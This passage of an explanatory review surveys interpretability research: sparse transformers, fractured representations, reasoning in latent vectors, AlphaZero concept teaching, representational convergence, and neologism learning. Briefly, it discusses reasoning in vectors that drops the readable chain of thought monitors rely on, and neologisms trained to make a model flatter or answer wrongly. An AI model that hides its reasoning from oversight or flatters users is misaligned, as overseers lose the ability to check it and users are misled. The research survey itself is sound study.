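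Drori set unused nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Averaging may give more faithful circuits, but Drori found that it needed about 100 nodes even for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism applies to the pruning and does not settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand.

The bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model, so the evidence for it is stronger than if it were only small. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

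### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit for one task also leaves out what its components do in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked at single weights across samples of the kind of text the models were trained on.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions.

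The share of nonzero weights that pass depends heavily on how strict the test is. In the table, the looser test checks each rule on one fresh sample of text, and the stricter test requires a reliable result across ten such samples.

| Model | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
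| Pythia-70m, a public dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test. Some of those weights may have a readable role that the rules can't express, because the rules only use nearby tokens. The percentages change by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models stays the same.

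A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. Its nine incoming weights seem to include separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. An analyst who looked only at the neuron would probably label it "detects digits" and miss this distinction.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Engineers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position.

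To measure readability, researchers had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then use that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. Random guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in the sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 in a dense model that predicted text equally well. A dense model with layers as wide as the sparse model's scored 0.667, so extra width alone explains only about a quarter of the gain.

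The model needed MLP layers eight times as wide to match the dense model's accuracy. This still takes much less computation than sparse weights, although the model is tiny and children's stories are an easy subject. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse neurons. Few experiments have measured how much mixing compression can cause in a model of real text.

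A third approach starts from a model that already exists. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained two language models to use as few attention links between tokens as possible while keeping the loss within a set limit. The larger model, OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its links. Its loss target was 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25. That difference means the model would give the correct token about 4% less probability on average. GPT-2, a much smaller model, kept 0.22% of its links, with a target of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48.

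The circuits for several standard tasks then needed 5 to 97 times fewer links. The researchers needed 9 attention heads instead of 61 to explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a sequence of letters. But the method simplifies only the routes between tokens, so the MLP layers, where much of the computation happens, stay as dense as before.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

So far, making models readable has either required more computation or reduced accuracy somewhat. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a network's disorder has no obvious benefit.

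Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the software altered and recombined the networks that drew them. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to produce the same picture, and the two skulls look identical.

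The networks take only a position as input, so the researchers could draw each neuron's response to every possible input as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth, and the network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork with many more patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

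In the bred network, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, while changing a single weight in the trained network distorts the picture without any clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a *fractured entangled representation*, fractured because the network builds the two halves of the face separately and entangled because changing one part disturbs others.

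The researchers also changed the weights in random directions and saw the same contrast. This test doesn't depend on any choice of axes, so it addressed the possibility that they had just analyzed the trained network along the wrong ones, as can happen when features don't line up with neurons.

### Does the disorder come from efficiency or from training?

For the skull, a shortage of space can't explain the trained network's disorder, because the orderly network has the same architecture and needs fewer patterns. The disorder looks more like duplicated work than tight packing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition itself probably results from such disorder. The toy models of superposition, however, pack features together simply because they have too few dimensions. Disorder and a shortage of dimensions could both cause superposition in the same network.

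It is less clear which part of the training is responsible. The bred network started small and grew, people guided it by taste, and nobody set the skull as a target. Its ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same kind of evolution to reproduce target pictures and got bloated networks. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than using gradient descent, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly decline to blame gradient descent alone.

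Later experiments support that caution. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a bred network, reset its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting neurons were symmetrical. The team also repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons from densely connected networks and retrained what was left. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer.

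Networks pruned by three standard methods kept the same number of weights but scored zero on the test, which measures how often a picture stays recognisable after one weight is changed. Adding or removing a few layers also lowered the score. Sparsity was therefore not enough to produce order, because it also mattered which connections remained.

Order can even speed up learning. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the first network's activation patterns, and penalised the first whenever its patterns were hard to compress:

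$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{compression}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons than one trained normally.

The researchers then tried the method on division with remainders, where small transformers often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. One ordinary transformer fitted its examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. With the best version of the penalty, the typical transformer generalised in about one-twelfth as many steps as one trained without it. But each step also involves training the second network, so the saving in computation would be smaller. People also may not be able to interpret a pattern just because a network can compress it.

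The picture networks have a more basic limitation as evidence about AI in general. Their training covers every pixel, so they never process an input they weren't trained on, whereas a credit model has to score new customers. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that a network trained on many different skulls might represent symmetry once, because it would be useful for all of them, but they do not test it.

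The paper's evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general way of adding or just more separate cases, and its answers alone can't show which.

### Reasoning in vectors

Writing out a chain of thought slows a model down. At each step, the model reduces its final activations, a list of numbers called a vector, to one token and then starts again from that token. Developers can skip this conversion and feed the vector back in as the next input.

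In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to do this by starting with written reasoning and replacing it with vectors a few steps at a time. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens, counting each vector as one token.

| Test | Reasoning in text | Reasoning in vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 42.9%, 25.0 tokens | 34.1%, 8.2 tokens |
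| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 98.8%, 92.5 tokens | 99.8%, 9.0 tokens |
| Logic that requires planning (ProsQA) | 77.5%, 49.4 tokens | 97.0%, 14.2 tokens |

Reasoning in vectors instead of text cut token use by between two thirds and nine tenths, but lowered the mathematics score by almost nine percentage points. Most of the large gain on the planning test came from the way the researchers gradually removed the text during training. A model that went through the same training, but had no vectors to reason with, scored 95.5%.

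In *CODI*, Shen and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap in mathematics. They trained GPT-2 so that its activations just before the answer matched those it would have had after reasoning in text. It scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for reasoning in text, and its reasoning was about a third as long. At this scale, a developer could give up the written record and get much shorter reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so the trade-off could be different for larger models.

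In both studies, the researchers could translate some of the vectors back into the intermediate numbers of a calculation. This requires access to the model's activations and a method of decoding them, while anyone can read a chain of thought. But a chain of thought doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes current chains of thought as informative about behaviour such as deception, but calls full reliance on them brittle.

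## Whether machine concepts match human ones

Sparse training can leave a network with few enough connections for a person to trace, but tracing them helps only if the person can recognise what the parts represent. The string-closing circuit was easy to follow partly because every programmer knows what an opening quote is. Other networks might use concepts that people don't have.

### The argument for concepts beyond human understanding

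The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards success, not familiarity.
2. Useful concepts exist that people lack.
3. A system that outperforms people will find some of them.
4. People may be unable to grasp some of what it finds.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a good example of how training rewards concepts for being useful rather than familiar to people. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so training could push it towards human concepts only if they helped it win. Language models, by contrast, learn to predict what people write, and human concepts help with that, so their training partly favours familiar concepts.

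Chess players have developed their concepts over centuries and probably still lack some useful ones. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's chess games contain features absent from human games. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind a well-known Go move, the 37th of the second game in 2016 between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played it.

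A system can outperform people without having new concepts, by applying familiar ones more accurately or by calculating further ahead. AlphaZero, for example, gets its superhuman results by combining its neural network with a search through possible continuations.

The premise about people is the weakest, because "unable to grasp" can mean three different things. Suppose a credit network tracks a quantity that has no name. The concept may only be unfamiliar, so that an analyst would understand it after a few good examples. It may be hard to learn, so that the analyst would need months of practice, a new notation or special software. Or it may be impossible to grasp, however much explanation, time and help the analyst had.

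The other premises make unknown concepts likely, but they don't establish whether people could learn them. Chess grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts. It would also be hard to prove that people can't grasp a concept, because a better explanation might have worked where one failed.

Been Kim, who co-wrote the paper on vocabulary, pictures machine concepts (M) and human concepts (H) as two overlapping circles. M−H holds the machine concepts that people lack, and H−M holds the reverse. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a smaller set within M−H called *alien concepts*, which matter to the model's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. M−H could therefore be very large without making networks incomprehensible, as long as few of its concepts are alien.

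### Familiar words for unfamiliar concepts

Researchers can also overestimate how much human and machine concepts overlap. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who look for human concepts in a network tend to find them, and then give a machine concept a human name that doesn't quite fit. For example, OpenAI researchers described a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, a single unit whose activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather use a new word for its concept, written as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, because it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways.

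Suppose analysts label a direction in a credit network "financial distress" because it matches their judgement for 950 of 1,000 customers. If the other 50 are all seasonal workers whose income stops every winter, the network is tracking something closer to "income has stopped", and the label is wrong for those workers.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so their paper is not independent evidence that M−H is large. They answer two objections. One is that the gap will close as models grow, since larger models have already acquired many more human concepts. They reply that this was true while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap again. They add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about why.

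The other objection is that existing language can already describe anything. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, but say the description could be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts. But if they are right that a long description may always be possible, machine concepts could be very hard to learn but still possible to grasp.

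### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without human examples. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's network while it learned chess.

They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose human-designed formula scores things like king safety and piece mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and pawn-structure features. They then trained probes to predict each concept from the network's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes on 30,000 others.

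Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a probe with that many inputs can find patterns by accident. McGrath and colleagues therefore penalised probes for using many activations. They also trained some probes to predict random numbers and others to predict the concepts directly from the board. Comparing the network's probes with those trained on the board shows how much the network's own computation adds.

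Many concepts were much easier to predict from the network than from the board. For Stockfish's overall score, the probes reached an $r^2$ above 0.75, which means their squared errors were less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average. This took about 64,000 training steps and ten layers of computation. The network also carried information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it represented the opponent's possible moves as well as its own. A second training run gave very similar results.

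Other concepts were hard to find. Several, many of them about pawns, had accuracy near zero. The network may lack these concepts, or the penalty on using many activations may have hidden them, because the board has more pawns than any other type of piece.

Some of the probes' errors came from a difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish that people can easily understand. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this, because a separate part of the program looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network benefits from representing the capture.

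The study is strong evidence that machine and human concepts overlap even when the machine learns without human data. The researchers couldn't measure which machine concepts humans lack, because they could only probe for concepts that somebody had already defined. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might be using something that merely accompanies the human concept, which is a common limit of probes.

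### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A more general reason to expect overlap is that people and machines describe the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects, which in this case correspond to training data such as photographs and text.

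Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ways of fitting the same data.

Testing this requires a way to compare networks whose activations have nothing in common, not even their number. Huh and colleagues give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions. For each item, they list the $k$ other items with the most similar activations in each model, and then count how many appear on both lists. With $n$ items, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ as the two lists for item $i$, the score is

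$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here is a made-up example with five items and two neighbours each. To keep it simple, each model places the items along a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in image model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Two nearest | dog, wolf | cat, wolf | dog, cat | bus, wolf | car, wolf |
| Position in language model | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
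| Two nearest | dog, car | cat, car | dog, cat | bus, cat | car, cat |
| Neighbours in common | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The models share six of ten neighbours, so the score is 0.6. This is only 0.1 above the average score for two unrelated models, which is $k/(n-1)$, or 0.5 here.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better also agree more with image models. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones agreed more with each other. But the highest agreement between language and image models was only about 0.16. This means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other. That is still far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance for 1,024 items. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

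They also list reasons why convergence might fail or mislead. Developers often try to build systems that resemble people, so networks may look alike partly by design. The argument also covers only systems trained for many tasks, and a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. This limits what the hypothesis implies for banks, since there is much less reason to expect convergence on anything general from a network that only predicts missed payments than from a large language model.

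### What still converges after recalibration

Much of the apparent convergence turned out to depend on how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can look more similar without being so.

The first concerns width, the number of activations a model has. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items. When researchers test wide models on few items, even unrelated activations get a positive CKA score, and the score rises with width. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this because its chance level depends on $k$ and $n$ rather than width.

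Depth also inflates scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers. They treat the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed as the new zero:

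$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ the threshold from the shuffles. If a pair of models scored 0.40 and the threshold were 0.35, the corrected score would be only 0.08.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. Before the correction, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to which, but they find little evidence that the overall geometry converges. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

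In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the contrast between local and global is misleading. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. In the example above, moving the car and the bus from 10 and 12 to 100 and 102 in the image model would leave every list of neighbours unchanged, even though the distance from the wolf to the car would grow from 7 to 97.

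You et al. therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they find the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then count the links the two models share. In the example, the image model links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–bus. The language model has cat–car instead of wolf–car, so three of the four links match.

On this measure, all 204 pairs of real models agreed more than chance would explain, and agreement generally rose with ability. The researchers then also required shared links to have similar lengths. At one setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's contribution by about 60%, the models kept 39% of their local agreement and 35% of their global agreement. Some drop was inevitable under a stricter test, so it is more informative that agreement rose less with model ability as the requirement tightened. More capable networks seem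 to converge on which things belong together, both locally and across this larger structure, but much less on how far apart those things are.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for this in which each thing has a few attributes and good models largely agree on which ones. A wolf might be an animal, wild and furry in both an image model and a language model. Items that share many attributes would then be neighbours in both models, even if one gave much more weight to "wild". To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to extract features from different models, and found that the features typically agreed more closely than the original activations. Models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that agreement depends on having enough examples.

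### Agreement between networks and agreement with people

None of these comparisons includes people, so two networks could agree perfectly because both use a concept that no person has. If people have missed a useful pattern in the world, the Platonic hypothesis predicts that strong networks will converge on it. Their agreement would then fall within M−H, the concepts that machines have and humans lack.

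Agreement also doesn't show what the networks represent. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of models share a structure of meaning, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation.

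Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans, and concluded that models and brains may share abstract structure. In most of these studies, researchers scanned volunteers' brains while they read or listened to something, gave the same material to a model, and used a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the model's activations.

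Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But Lin and colleagues, whose work the review covers, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Larger models may do better partly because they supply more numbers to the formula, much as width inflates CKA.

These tests check whether a model contains what is needed to predict the brain, but not the reverse. Even a model with a perfect score could contain thousands of concepts that no brain has, so the tests can't settle whether machine concepts match human ones.

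### Explanatory optimism

Interpretability researchers have to assume that someone will be able to understand most of what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture called the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. In both forms, people may use notes, tools, good explanations and as much time as they need.

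The conjecture is based on an analogy with computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. People might similarly be able to understand anything that another intelligence of the same class can explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the conjecture and leave it to others to define the class.

The comparison with computers also has a weakness. Lillicrap and Kording observed that a person could carry out every step of an image-recognising network's computation without understanding it.

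One alien concept that was important to a model's behaviour would refute the strong form. Refuting the weak form would require showing that people can't understand most of the important behaviour. That first requires a way to measure "most", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of variance explained. They think a convincing refutation should lead researchers in the field to consider changing direction.

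Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, suggest a test for individual models. Researchers would try to rewrite a model as simpler parts without changing what it computes, using a measure of simplicity that favours forms people find easy to read. If no simpler version exists, the optimistic view is wrong about that model. However, researchers may fail to find a simpler version even if one exists. Gauderis and colleagues also warn that a short description isn't necessarily easy to understand.

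A bank could have trouble explaining its decisions even if the strong form were true. A loan officer may have only a few minutes for a case, and a refused applicant may have only a letter, so neither could learn a concept that takes a specialist six months to learn.

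## Whether people can learn machine concepts and use explanations

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of the world's strongest chess players could learn concepts that AlphaZero used and human players apparently did not. They extracted the concepts from the network, gave the players a short lesson in them, and tested the players before and after the lesson.

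### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Probes only work for concepts that somebody has already defined, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices. Before each move, AlphaZero's search picks the line of play it rates highest. If a concept underlies that choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one.

The researchers assume that a concept is a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for those of a rejected line, they solve

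$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The problem is *convex*, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two lines. In this made-up example, the layer has three activations and the gap must be at least 1.

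| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one move | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| After two moves | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

Only the first activation is higher along the chosen line both times. The smallest vector that gives the required gap is (0.5, 0, 0), so the solver returns a concept that uses only the first activation.

AlphaZero's layers are far larger. To rule out accidental solutions, the researchers compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off at several points. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by preventing something.

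### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

This procedure produces many directions, but most are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed the search from the start by using only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the other.

They then checked whether each concept could be taught to another network, using *prototypes*, which are other chess positions that satisfy the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain didn't come only from having a stronger teacher. This stage removed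 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. For each set of games, the researchers ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in the resulting activations. They then tried to rebuild $v$ from $k$ human directions $u^h_i$ and from $k$ AlphaZero directions $u^a_i$:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_\beta \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u^h_i \Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u^a_i \Big\|^2$$

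A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score measures what grandmasters play, which can differ from what they know. A player may understand an idea but avoid it because it looks too risky.

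### What the grandmasters learned

All four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, or described the concepts in words.

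| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player gained 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16 (44%) better than 7 out of 15 (47%). The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

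One grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept that involves quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which tempts Black to push a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

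In another puzzle for the same concept, White eventually sacrifices a pawn near its king. The grandmaster called the preparatory move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two puzzles isn't obvious. They summarise another concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The players may have learned to use concepts that neither they nor the researchers could define. That kind of learning would be of little use to a bank that has to explain its decision in a refusal letter.

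### How much the chess study proves

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the five concepts without improvement were harder to learn or had harder test puzzles.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least 0.3 and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

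A comparison group would also have helped, because the players may simply have started to look for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. Some grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made that comparison with the student networks but describe no equivalent for people.

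A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable answer key in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, although it can mark a good alternative as wrong. A credit model's outputs can't serve as an answer key in the same way, because an analyst who learned to agree with them might be copying the model's mistakes. A lender would have to check the analyst's judgments against what borrowers later did.

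The study shows at most that some machine concepts are learnable. It can't show what share of them are, because the filters had already removed any candidate that an earlier version of AlphaZero failed to learn. Some of those candidates were probably useless, but others may have been useful and too hard to teach.

### Inventing a word and asking the model to define it

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid describing concepts in words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) instead tested inventing new words for machine concepts, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. Three of the researchers had proposed this approach earlier.

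Hewitt and colleagues added a new token to the model and froze everything except the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. Each training example consisted of a question, the instruction "Give me a … answer" with the new token in the gap, and an answer with the desired property, such as being very short. Gradient descent adjusted the embedding until the model favoured such answers over its usual ones. The researchers did this for seven properties, with 2,100 examples each, and tested the new tokens on 100 other questions.

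They scored each new word by how far it moved Gemma's answers from their ordinary form toward the training answers. For instance, ordinary answers averaged 778 words and the long training answers averaged 1,512. With the new word for "long", Gemma's answers averaged about 1,040 words, which is 36% of the way from 778 to 1,512.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what each new word meant. In one version, Gemma listed synonyms. In another, it answered twelve questions about the word, and a larger model condensed the replies into a single instruction. To check these definitions, the researchers substituted them for the new word and measured the effect on Gemma's answers.

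| Property | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words work well, and the long definitions usually do too, which is surprising because nobody trained Gemma to describe the words. But a definition can produce the right score while describing something else. For example, the definition for wrong answers describes replies made of random words, strings of characters and broken sentences. Such replies are wrong, but a person who read the definition would not expect a fluent answer containing a false fact.

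The synonyms look even less informative. For the word that makes Gemma use "like" more often, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had started training that word's embedding from the embedding for "single", so the synonyms seem to reflect this starting point rather than the effect the word was trained to have.

Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produces single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, because it has the meaning for models but not for people. Ordinary English words in a model's description of itself may therefore not have their ordinary meaning.

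Most of these properties are human ideas that the researchers chose in advance. The closest to a machine concept was "likely", meaning that a stronger model gives the answer a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a new word for the concept, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. People can therefore use the word to ask for likely answers, but the tests did not measure whether anyone who used it or read its definition came to understand what makes an answer likely.

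### Learning from a model in conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should explain themselves as a good teacher would, by adapting to what each user already knows. Over a long conversation, the model would infer what the user understands, offer explanations unprompted and set exercises. In one hypothetical example, a talking version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and designs puzzles to match.

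They suggest using prediction to test whether the student has learned the machine concept. After the lesson, the student says whether the concept applies to new cases, and the researchers compare the answers with the model's. This is a stricter test than asking people whether they feel they understand.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. A conversation may miss important behaviour, and the method works only if the model cooperates. Models often can't explain their own behaviour accurately, so even a cooperative one may teach a person something false. Each conversation also depends on the person's replies, which makes controlled comparisons difficult and expensive. For high-stakes uses, they recommend inspecting the model directly instead.

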